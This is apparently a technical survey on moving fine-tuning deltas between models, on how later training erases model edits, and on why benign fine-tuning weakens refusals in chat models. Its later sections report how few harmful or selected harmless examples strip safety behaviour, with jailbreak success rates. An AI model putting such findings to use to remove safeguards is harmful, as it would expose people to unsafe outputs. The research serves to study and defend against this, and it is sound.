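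The researchers also ran a control that the work on learned rotations lacks, using the same matrices to transfer a random delta to a wider CLIP model. Accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points. The real deltas raised it by 5.8 points with 32 alignment images and by 10.7 points with 1,600, so the gain depended on what the source model had learned.

THESEUS is also less sensitive than GradFix to the scaling coefficient. In transfers between models of the same architecture, accuracy with THESEUS was 71.2 percent at a coefficient of 1 and 73.3 percent at 2, while accuracy with GradFix fell from 54.5 to 36.1 percent. The drop is unsurprising because GradFix guarantees an improvement only for small changes to the weights.

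The researchers also moved deltas from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. They doubled the source's layers by inserting, after each layer, the average of that layer and the next. This cut the source model's accuracy to 8.5 percent, but the resulting deltas still raised the target's accuracy from 73.6 to 80.2 percent. Fine-tuning the target directly gave 94.6 percent.

BiCo, the method developed by Son and colleagues, aligns the output side differently. At each step of plain gradient descent, a layer's weights change by the product of two things: the activation x that enters the layer and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Over many steps of size η, these products add up to the delta:

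δ = −Σ η gᵀx

One side of the delta therefore follows the axes of the input activations, and the other follows the axes of the output gradients. BiCo computes R_in from activations, as THESEUS does, but computes R_out from gradients. The gradients require labelled examples, but BiCo does not have to search for a coefficient.

Both alignments were needed for the best accuracy. With 100 labelled pictures per task, aligning only the inputs gave 61.2 percent accuracy, below the unedited model's 62.2 percent. Aligning only the outputs gave 70.5 percent, and aligning both gave 79.7 percent.

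Son and colleagues also compared the two models' activations before alignment. The activations had very low cosine similarity but high centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. The models arrange the pictures in much the same pattern but along different axes, a difference that a rotation can correct.

This table compares the methods on CLIP models of the same architecture, using five pictures per class where a method needs data:

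| Method | Needs from the task | Preserves | Share of gain, THESEUS paper | Share of gain, BiCo paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw addition | Nothing | The whole delta | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| TransFusion | Nothing | All entries, in a new order | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GradFix | Labelled examples | Entries that fit the gradient | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| THESEUS | Unlabelled examples | The delta's size and rank | 0.42 | 0.22 |
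| BiCo | Labelled examples | The delta's size and rank | Not tested | 0.58 |

Each paper reports the best results for its own method, and THESEUS recovers only about half as much in Son and colleagues' tests as in the THESEUS paper. BiCo is probably better than THESEUS, since it also recovers a larger share than the THESEUS paper reports for THESEUS, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

BiCo works nearly as well when the two models differ in shape. It recovered 0.54 of the gain on a wider model and 0.53 on one that was both wider and deeper. In its own paper, THESEUS recovered at most 0.47 of the gain for the same architecture, 0.34 for a wider model and 0.32 for a wider and deeper one.

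There is less evidence for language models. Son and colleagues moved deltas from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, then trained a simple classifier on the frozen model's outputs. With 200 examples, average accuracy on five text tasks was 71.1 percent without a delta, 74.8 with THESEUS and 76.1 with BiCo. Fully fine-tuning T5-Large gave 86.8 percent.

Moving a difference in output probabilities instead of weights also avoids the need for alignment. *Logit Grafting* takes the difference between the token scores of a small post-trained model and its base model, and adds it to a larger model's scores during generation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, this recovered 84 to 92 percent of the mathematics gain for a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. A Qwen source also helped a Llama model after a mapping between their vocabularies.

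### A safety direction that apparently needed no alignment

One result seems to contradict the need for alignment. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, strengthen refusals by editing a model's weights along a direction in its activations. This safety direction, s, is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, scaled to length 1. The layers of a transformer all add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. To every matrix W that writes to this stream, the researchers add a rank-one change:

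W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average row of W, and α sets the strength of the edit.

The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct have residual streams of the same width, so a direction from one fits the other. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried both directions in both models, without alignment, and measured how often attacks succeeded (in percent):

| Edited model | Attack test | No edit | 14B direction | 32B direction |
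|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | DAN | 32.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 14B | HarmBench | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 81.2 | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| 32B | DAN | 42.0 | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| 32B | HarmBench | 18.4 | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| 32B | WildJailbreak | 83.3 | 76.9 | 72.6 |

The 32B direction did at least as well as the 14B direction in both models. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned a better representation of safety.

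If the two models' axes were unrelated, however, the 32B direction would be essentially random in the 14B model and almost perpendicular to its safety direction. Either the models share some axes, or pushing the 14B model in any of many directions can make it refuse more. Testing a random direction at the same strength would help distinguish these explanations, but Abu Shairah and colleagues report no such control for this pair.

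*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) included random directions in experiments on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found that the increase in refusals depended on the direction, which makes a generic effect less likely. But those experiments used different models and changed activations rather than weights.

Two other details weaken the result as evidence about transfer. First, w̄ comes from the model being edited, so only s moves between models. Second, the tests of the swapped directions cover attacks and general ability, but not refusals of harmless requests. The edit didn't simply break the 14B model, whose general knowledge hardly changed (78.5 on MMLU with the 32B direction, compared with 78.8 unedited), but it may have made the model refuse more requests of every kind.

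The result therefore supports only the claim that, for one pair of models from one family, a direction from the larger model improved the smaller one's scores against attacks. It doesn't show that separately pretrained models generally share axes. Measuring the cosine similarity between the two directions would be a quick first check.

### Whether a shared basin is necessary

Transfer doesn't require a shared basin in the ordinary sense. BiCo recovered about half of the available gain when transferring between a 12-layer model and a 24-layer one, even though no straight line connects their weights and so there is no loss barrier to measure.

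Alignment may reveal a basin that the models already share. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that linear connectivity typically fails between raw weights but often appears after accounting for symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) considers rotations and other transformations as well as reordering, and reports linear paths with little or no loss barrier between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. But the main THESEUS and BiCo experiments compared accuracies and activations, not loss barriers, so they don't show that connectivity made the translated deltas work.

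Similar activations may be the more important condition. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports that 64 percent of 135 attempts to replace layers of one model with layers from another succeeded. The similarity of the two models' activations at the join predicted success fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing whole layers is a more drastic change than adding a delta, but both require the new weights to work with the activations they receive.

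Models from one lineage often have matching activations, so a team can add a stored delta with almost no extra work. Between separate lineages, the team needs access to both models, examples of the task and an alignment step, and even the best method in the table loses about two-fifths of the gain. Transfer therefore does not require a shared basin, but the shared history that usually comes with one makes transfer much easier.

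## How later training removes an edit

Each training step after an edit can move the weights away from the values that made the edit work. How much of the edit remains depends on how far and, even more, in which direction the weights move.

### The curvature formula

Let L be the loss on the edited behavior, such as the loss on questions about an edited fact, and let d be the change that later training makes to the weights. If the edit brought L to a minimum, L has no slope there, and it rises by about

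```
damage ≈ ½ dᵀKd
```

The curvature matrix K contains the second derivatives of L at the edited weights.

Suppose two directions have curvatures of 100 and 0.01, and training moves the weights by 0.1 in each. The movement in the sharp direction does ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 of damage, and the movement in the flat direction does ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005. To do the same damage in the flat direction as in the sharp one, training would have to move the weights by 10, a hundred times as far. Direction therefore matters more than distance, which is consistent with the basin measurements of Chen and colleagues, whose models withstood long random changes but lost every ability after a tiny step in the most damaging direction.

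K has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to compute for a large model, so researchers often estimate it with the Fisher information matrix, F. They draw answers from the model, take the gradient s of each answer's log-probability, and average the products ssᵀ. Many keep only the diagonal, which holds the average squared gradient for each weight. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method for preserving abilities, penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to that value.

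The Fisher matrix F can also be used to estimate how much a small weight change d alters the model's output probabilities. The KL divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ, is roughly ½ dᵀFd.

The curvature formula holds only for small movements, and only if the edit reached a minimum of its loss. If it didn't, the loss also changes by g·d, where g is the gradient remaining after the edit and d is the change in the weights during later training. This term can be negative, so later training can strengthen an incomplete edit.

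### Why unrelated training hits sensitive directions

Training on a new task can move a network's weights disproportionately along the few directions in which the old task's loss curves most sharply. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in image classifiers trained on one task and then on another. Nearly 10 percent of the second task's first update lay along the sharpest 0.06 percent of directions of the first task's loss, well over a hundred times the share expected by chance. The update also favored sharp directions when the second task was classifying the sentiment of text, which is unrelated to images.

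Peng and colleagues rewrite the damage as a product:

```
damage ≈ ½ × alignment × ‖d‖² × average curvature
```

The alignment is 1 for a random change. In the experiments it was around 1,000, so training on the second task did about a thousand times as much damage as a random change of the same length.

One explanation for the alignment is that the weights left by the first task constrain which weights the second task changes. Suppose a network has a hundred hidden units, but its output layer has learned to use only one. Of the weights leading into the hidden layer, only that unit's weights affect the first task's loss. When the second task begins, its error signal passes back through the same output layer, so it also changes only those weights, whatever the new data are. Real networks use more than one unit, but training with a penalty on large weights tends to make them rely on a few directions.

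The mathematical proof is narrower than the experiments, covering only networks without nonlinear units and only the first training step on the second task, whose data are a random rotation of the first task's data. In a nonlinear network, different inputs can activate different units, which may weaken the effect. The formula matched the measured damage best at the start of the second task.

An intervention by Peng and colleagues provides better evidence. Existing methods keep updates away from the activations that earlier tasks use, and the intervention added a similar restriction for the error signals that pass backward through the network. On ten image tasks learned in sequence, this cut the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 8.4 to 1.4 percentage points. The updates did not become smaller and the curvature did not fall, so the improvement evidently came from lower alignment.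 However, these experiments used small networks and whole tasks, and an edited fact in a language model may behave differently.

### Factual edits after fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested edited facts in 254 configurations. They edited up to 10,000 facts at a time with three methods:

- MEMIT extends the lookup-table approach of ROME to thousands of facts at once.
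- AlphaEdit makes a similar change but confines it to directions that the model's existing knowledge doesn't use.
- MEND trains a small separate network to turn an example of the new fact into a weight change.

They then fine-tuned the edited models with LoRA, with DoRA or on all the weights, mostly using common-sense questions unrelated to the edits. The table gives success rates in percent on zsRE, a set of factual questions, where an edit counts as successful if the new answer is the model's most likely one:

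| Method and edits | GPT-J before | LoRA | DoRA | Full | Llama 2 before | LoRA | DoRA | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 100 | 99.1 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 98.0 | 86.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 22.7 |
| MEMIT, 1,000 | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 | 96.6 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 48.2 | 14.0 |
| AlphaEdit, 100 | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 93.3 | 58.0 | 93.3 | 21.8 |
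| AlphaEdit, 1,000 | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 | 89.8 | 50.0 | 23.6 | 74.6 | 84.3 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 24.4 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes more edits than LoRA or DoRA. This is true of Llama 2, where full fine-tuning cut AlphaEdit's success from 93.3 to 21.8 percent, the largest drop in their table. But in GPT-J with up to 1,000 edits, LoRA lowered edit success by 10 to 15 points, while full fine-tuning lowered it by about a point at most. The researchers measured changes in activations but not in weights, so we can't tell whether full fine-tuning changed Llama 2's weights more than GPT-J's, or in a way that did more damage to the edits.

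For 100 AlphaEdit edits, the paper reports the same success rate before and after DoRA fine-tuning, to two decimal places, in both models. This looks like a copying error. The paper also reports that at most 25.3 percent of successful edits in GPT-J later failed. But in that same case success fell from 89.8 to 50.0 percent, which would require at least 44 percent of them to fail, so the two results must be based on different ways of counting edits.

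Fine-tuning with DoRA also lowered the success rate of 1,000 zsRE edits made with MEND, from 68.3 to 49.8 percent in GPT-J and from 71.2 to 53.0 percent in Llama 2.

CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements, has an easier test because the model only has to prefer the new answer to the old one. MEND failed even this test more than 99 percent of the time before any fine-tuning, so there were almost no successful edits for fine-tuning to remove. Edits made to GPT-J with the other two methods mostly survived fine-tuning, with success at 94 percent or more in every case except 10,000 AlphaEdit edits followed by DoRA, where it was 82.0 percent.

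In Llama 2, full fine-tuning reduced CounterFact success to 47–49 percent in five of the six cases. The sixth repeats the zsRE figures exactly and is probably another error. Before editing, Llama 2 preferred the new answer about 20 percent of the time. If fine-tuning had simply undone the edits, success should have returned to about that level. A result near 50 percent suggests that the model no longer had much preference for either answer.

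Fine-tuning can remove an edit without restoring the old fact. One model originally answered "Paris" when asked where the engraver Laurent Cars worked. It answered "Philadelphia" after an edit and "London" after fine-tuning. In the examples the researchers examined by hand, edits to common words such as "English" and "piano" tended to last, while those to rare words such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, tended to disappear.

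Some edits took effect only after fine-tuning. One edit was meant to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, but the edited model answered "United States". After fine-tuning, it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues think that edits made together can block one another, and that fine-tuning sometimes removes the blocking edit. Fine-tuning might also just favor common words. In one test, full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL after 1,000 MEMIT edits made more edits succeed than it removed, raising the success rate from 77.9 to 81.2 percent.

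Later training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, usually removed more edits than training on common-sense questions. For 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, the success rate was 75.6 percent after DoRA fine-tuning on HotpotQA and 89.9 percent after DoRA fine-tuning on the common-sense questions.

### Training only some of the layers

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned only the layers that held the edits, or only the other layers. They report that both removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer, but this conclusion depends on two doubtful figures. Their layer comparison gives different success rates for fine-tuning all of Llama 2 than their main results do, and the figures match those for DoRA on GPT2-XL exactly. These are the success rates for AlphaEdit on CounterFact, in percent:

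| Layers trained in Llama 2 | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| All, according to the layer comparison | 98.0 | 90.6 |
| All, LoRA in the main results | 66.0 | 52.4 |
| All, DoRA in the main results | 61.0 | 56.9 |
| Edited layers only | 66.0 | 57.8 |
| Other layers only | 72.0 | 60.3 |

If the main results are correct, training every layer removes at least as many edits as training only some of them. Training only the edited layers also made the model worse at learning the new tasks. With 100 edits, it averaged 65 percent on those tasks, compared with 81 to 82 percent for the other two training choices.

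In the last row of the table, edits faded even though fine-tuning left every edited layer unchanged. The edited answer depends on the whole network, since other layers supply the activations that trigger the edit and process its output. The curvature matrix K therefore also has large entries outside the edited layers, and freezing the edited layers isn't enough to protect an edit.

### AlphaEdit and the null space

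AlphaEdit's edits often faded faster than MEMIT's. With 100 zsRE edits in Llama 2, AlphaEdit's score fell 35 points after LoRA fine-tuning, while MEMIT's fell 10. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the location of AlphaEdit's edits is the cause. A weight matrix W turns an incoming activation x into Wx. To protect existing knowledge, AlphaEdit allows only changes Δ for which Δx is nearly zero on a large set of known facts. This confines its edits to the null space, the directions that the activations for those facts don't use. According to this account, the null space doesn't affect the loss during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can overwrite the edits there.

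A direction with no effect on the loss gets no gradient. For one training example, the gradient with respect to W is gxᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. Multiplying this by a direction n in the null space gives g(x·n), which is zero if x has no component along n. Plain gradient descent would then leave that part of W, including the edit in it, unchanged.

Fine-tuning could still change weights along the null space in other ways. The new data may produce activations that the protected facts did not, penalties on large weights shrink the weights in every direction, and common optimizers enlarge small gradients. Changes in earlier layers could also alter the activation that triggers the edit.

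The success rates don't show that AlphaEdit's edits generally survive fine-tuning worse than MEMIT's. With 1,000 zsRE edits in GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning lowered both methods' success by 14.6 points. With 10,000 CounterFact edits, it lowered MEMIT's success from 99.1 to 94.3 percent, while AlphaEdit's stayed at 99 percent. In Llama 2, with 1,000 or more zsRE edits, AlphaEdit started far above MEMIT but ended at about the same level after LoRA. MEMIT may have lost less there because it had fewer fragile edits to begin with. A direct test would be to remove the null-space part of the fine-tuning change from the fine-tuned model and see whether the edits come back.

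Edits that disappeared during fine-tuning may simply have been weaker from the start. They had changed the model's activations less than surviving edits did, though this comparison used only 20 edits of each kind. Fine-tuning itself changed activations more than editing did, and in a nearly perpendicular direction.

### Edits to image generators

*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on text-to-image models. Edits to how an object or a public role appears became less effective under all four fine-tuning methods tested.

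The results for an edit against gender stereotypes are less clear. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit lowered the average gender ratio across six professions from 0.77 to 0.55, where about 0.5 seems to mean an even split. Fine-tuning the edited model gave averages between 0.49 and 0.61, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for fine-tuning the unedited model, so on average much of the edit survived.

He et al. emphasize the changes within single professions, which averaged 0.06 to 0.12 depending on the method. But they generated only 30 images per profession, and two samples of that size from the same model would differ by about 0.10 on average by chance if its outputs were evenly split.

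### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning often does less damage to a model's existing abilities than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using both methods on the same prompts. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same prompt. They tried dozens of training settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well.

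Scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning, but with supervised fine-tuning they fell, most sharply in mathematics, as the model got better at the new task.

Shenfeld and colleagues say the difference arises because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. Suppose any even number is a correct answer, and the model says "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with 0.2 and "7" with 0.2. Keeping only its correct answers gives 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "2". The KL divergence of these new probabilities from the old ones is log(1/0.8), or 0.22. A supervised dataset might instead always use "2" as the answer. A model that learns to do the same is also always correct, but its divergence from the old probabilities is log(1/0.2), or 1.61.

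To test the idea, the researchers trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever kind of training they used, compared with 71 percent in the language models. They then worked out which correct labels for the digits would change the network's outputs least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

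The same experiment is evidence against using the curvature formula to predict forgetting. The size of the weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix for the old task, accounted for only 58 percent of the variation in forgetting. The spectral norm of the change, which ignores the old task, did just as well. The weights may have moved too far for a local formula to work.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that changes in a model's answers to new prompts often don't predict forgetting on old ones. When they trained models that handle both images and text on a varied series of reasoning tasks, standard reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting. Many reinforcement learning methods include a penalty on KL divergence, but they compute it on the current task's data, so it doesn't directly limit changes in behavior on earlier tasks.

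Other recent results mostly suggest that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when robot-control models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, and large losses with supervised fine-tuning. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found negligible loss of instruction-following in several reasoning models after further reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits, but that the model learned the new task more slowly. Comparing the two methods after equal amounts of training would therefore bias the result toward reinforcement learning, which is why Shenfeld and colleagues compared models at equal skill.

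All of these experiments measured broad abilities. A fact inserted by MEMIT may not benefit in the same way, especially if the edit was weak to begin with.

### Checkpoints that score alike but respond differently

Two checkpoints can pass the same tests and still respond differently to the same further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, call this hidden difference a pretraining imprint. They made six copies of an early one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint, which had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then used identical supervised fine-tuning to teach all six copies to refuse harmful requests.

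At that point, the web copy refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2 percent. The researchers then trained both with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The pairs rewarded general helpfulness and did not target refusals. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points for the web copy, 24.0 for the safety copy, and 37.8 for a copy that had skipped the additional pretraining.

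Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisor problems gave a similar result. Both copies learned to solve about 59 percent of the problems, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and only 6.1 points in the safety copy.

In the one run where the researchers checked, DPO had moved the weights of the two copies by almost the same relative distance, 0.001667 and 0.001668, so distance can't explain the difference in damage. Under the curvature formula, either the safety copy's refusals were less sensitive to movement or DPO moved that copy's weights in a less harmful direction.

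Alternatively, the safety copy may have refused no more often than the web copy but by a wider margin. A refusal rate wouldn't show this because, like right-or-wrong scoring, it doesn't measure how close the model was to complying. Comparing the two copies' probabilities of refusing before DPO would test this.

The order of the pretraining data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two further copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test that mixes safe and unsafe requests, refusal fell during DPO by 34.8 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by 50.7 points in the copy trained on it first. The later web text had apparently removed most of the protection, though the copies' behavior before DPO would not have revealed that the protection existed.

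The safety copy also refused more harmless requests than the web copy, so some of what it kept was excessive caution. Adding the same amount of safety text later in pretraining reduced the protection, from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure varied by 4.5 points between runs. The overall result also held in another small model, Pythia-1B, where the web copy lost 25.3 points and the safety copy lost 10.5.

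Another experiment suggests that hidden differences can arise late in an ordinary pretraining run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same mathematics training to two checkpoints, saved after 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. The earlier one then scored 36.3 percent on graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8 percent. In *No Second Run* (2026), a base model's average score fell from 61.4 to 60.8 between two checkpoints, while the score after fine-tuning rose from 66.2 to 66.8. Those differences are small enough to be noise, and the amount of fine-tuning varied with the stage of pretraining.

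## Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal

Refusal is a trained behavior, and later training can weaken it even when the new examples are harmless and unrelated to safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this with two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

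Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples raised the share of answers with the top harmfulness score from 1.8 to 88.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 50 percent for Llama. Harmless data also raised the share, though by less. One pass through Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, raised it from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. After training on Dolly, a similar dataset, the shares were 23.9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1 percent for Llama. In Llama, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers.

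Developers can't easily screen out harmless examples that weaken refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that these examples contain nothing for a toxicity filter to flag.

### How newer models fare

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca and tested them on the harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' benchmark. They also tested versions that they had first trained on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The table gives the percentage of requests that received an unsafe answer:

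| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1, extra refusals | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5, extra refusals | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

A hundred harmless examples can still undo most refusals if training changes all the weights. But this training also damaged Llama's general knowledge. Its score on the MMLU test fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after 100 examples and to 28.0 after 5,000, where guessing would score about 25. Guo and colleagues used much smaller batches than the standard recipe Qi and colleagues had followed, and a learning rate two and a half times as high. Part of the lost refusal is probably due to these harsher settings, rather than to any special weakness of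 safety.

Gentler training can be nearly harmless. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA for 250 steps on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. The model's average harmfulness score, again on a 1-to-5 scale, was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after.

LoRA doesn't always preserve refusal, though. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a substantial rise in harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B and 32B after one pass through Dolly with LoRA, again at a high learning rate. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that training on 100 school mathematics problems raised the harmfulness score of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.63 with LoRA and to 3.42 with full fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 3B started at 1.11 and scored 1.10 after training on the same problems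 with LoRA and 1.38 after full fine-tuning.

Models that take audio are vulnerable too. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on specially selected harmless audio raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87 percent.

The outcome varies too much with the model, the learning rate and the method for a single figure to describe current models. These text models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

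### Examples that conflict with refusal

One explanation blames a small number of examples. Let g_s be the gradient of the loss on refusals, and g the gradient of the loss on one harmless example. A training step of size η on that example changes the refusal loss by about

−η g_s · g

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, g_s · g is negative and the step makes the model worse at refusing. A few training examples that produce such steps could cause most of the decline in refusal, even in a large dataset.

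There is decent evidence that the choice of examples matters. Earlier researchers had selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat were most like those of harmful examples. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on these, its harmfulness score reached 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random Alpaca examples. For Qwen3-1.7B the scores were 3.68 and 2.92. Examples selected using one model therefore also made newer models more harmful than random examples did, although with LoRA they made Llama 3.2 no more harmful than random ones did.

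Guo and colleagues tried the opposite selection, using two published ranking methods to find the 100 Alpaca examples that conflict least with refusal. They trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on them and again measured the percentage of unsafe answers:

| Version | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruct model | 52.7 | 66.7 | 76.2 |
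| With 256 extra refusals | 54.2 | 61.8 | 83.0 |
| With about 10,000 extra refusals | 54.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

They conclude that random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples all break safety to a comparable degree, but the low-conflict examples did less damage than the random ones in five of the six comparisons, by up to 29 percentage points. They give no figures for high-conflict examples in this comparison. The results do show that a few bad examples aren't necessary to break safety, because even the least conflicting examples left the model giving unsafe answers to more than half of the requests. The least conflicting examples in Alpaca may still conflict a little, so these results don't show what a dataset with no conflict would do.

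### Examples the model would have refused

If a chat model falsely refuses a harmless prompt, fine-tuning it on a helpful answer to that prompt trains it to answer instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues propose that this training can also make the model more likely to answer harmful requests.

A simplified calculation shows why the refusal rate should matter. Suppose a single number z, the log-odds of refusing, controls the probability p that the model refuses a prompt. Training on an answer raises log(1 − p), whose slope with respect to z is −p. This training therefore pushes z down with a strength of 0.06 if the model refuses the prompt 6 percent of the time, and 0.88 if it refuses 88 percent of the time.

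To test the idea, Wang and colleagues took 100 Alpaca examples and searched for four rewrites of each prompt that were increasingly likely to trigger a refusal. They left the answers unchanged. Then they trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each of the four sets:

| Prompts refused before training | Harmfulness score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

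Since the answers were the same in all four sets, the prompts must have caused the difference. But the rewriting may also have made the prompts that trigger more refusals resemble harmful requests more closely or fit their answers less well. More than half of the rise came between the first two levels, which the simplified model doesn't predict. With only one training run per level, some of that unevenness could be noise.

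A high initial refusal rate on harmless training prompts isn't enough by itself to weaken refusal of harmful requests. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted alarming keywords into harmless prompts. With four keywords at the end of each prompt, the model at first refused 94 percent of the prompts, and after training it failed to refuse 5 percent of harmful requests. With the same four keywords scattered through each prompt, it at first refused 91 percent of the prompts, and after training it failed to refuse 69 percent of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can learn to ignore words in a fixed place without changing how it refuses in general, but can't use that shortcut when the words could be anywhere.

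The models trained this way were also less harmful than you would expect from their refusal rates. After training on 1,000 rewritten examples, a model gave no recognizable refusal to 94 percent of harmful requests, but its average harmfulness score was only 2.47, compared with about 4.6 to 4.7 on the same test after training on openly harmful examples. Evidently, many of its answers gave little harmful help even though they didn't refuse.

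This mechanism can't account for all the damage from ordinary data. Llama 3.1 8B initially refused only 2 percent of the 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected using gradients. After training on them, it still scored 2.24 for harmfulness on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 1.69 after training on ordinary Alpaca examples.

### Curvature that bends the path of training

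Springer and colleagues look for a cause in the shape of the loss instead of the data. They first note that if refusals depend on d sensitive directions out of n, a random change to the weights puts only about d/n of its squared length into those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one millionth. Unrelated training should then leave refusals almost untouched, but it often weakens them.

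Their answer is that the path of training bends. They make three assumptions:

1. The loss on refusals curves sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in the others.
2. The first step of fine-tuning has almost no component in the sharp directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later steps toward them.

They also assume that the model starts at a minimum of the refusal loss, so that the curvature formula from the previous section applies.

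Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H its curvature matrix. If the steps are very small, the weights move with velocity −g. The gradient changes as they move, which adds an acceleration of Hg. After a training time t, the number of steps multiplied by their size, the weights have moved by

```
−t g  +  ½ t² H g  +  terms of order t³
```

The first term of this movement nearly vanishes in the sensitive directions, by the second assumption. The next term doesn't, by the third, so the drift into those directions grows as t². The damage is proportional to the square of the drift, so it grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the predicted damage by 16. The refusal rate would barely change for a while and then collapse rapidly.

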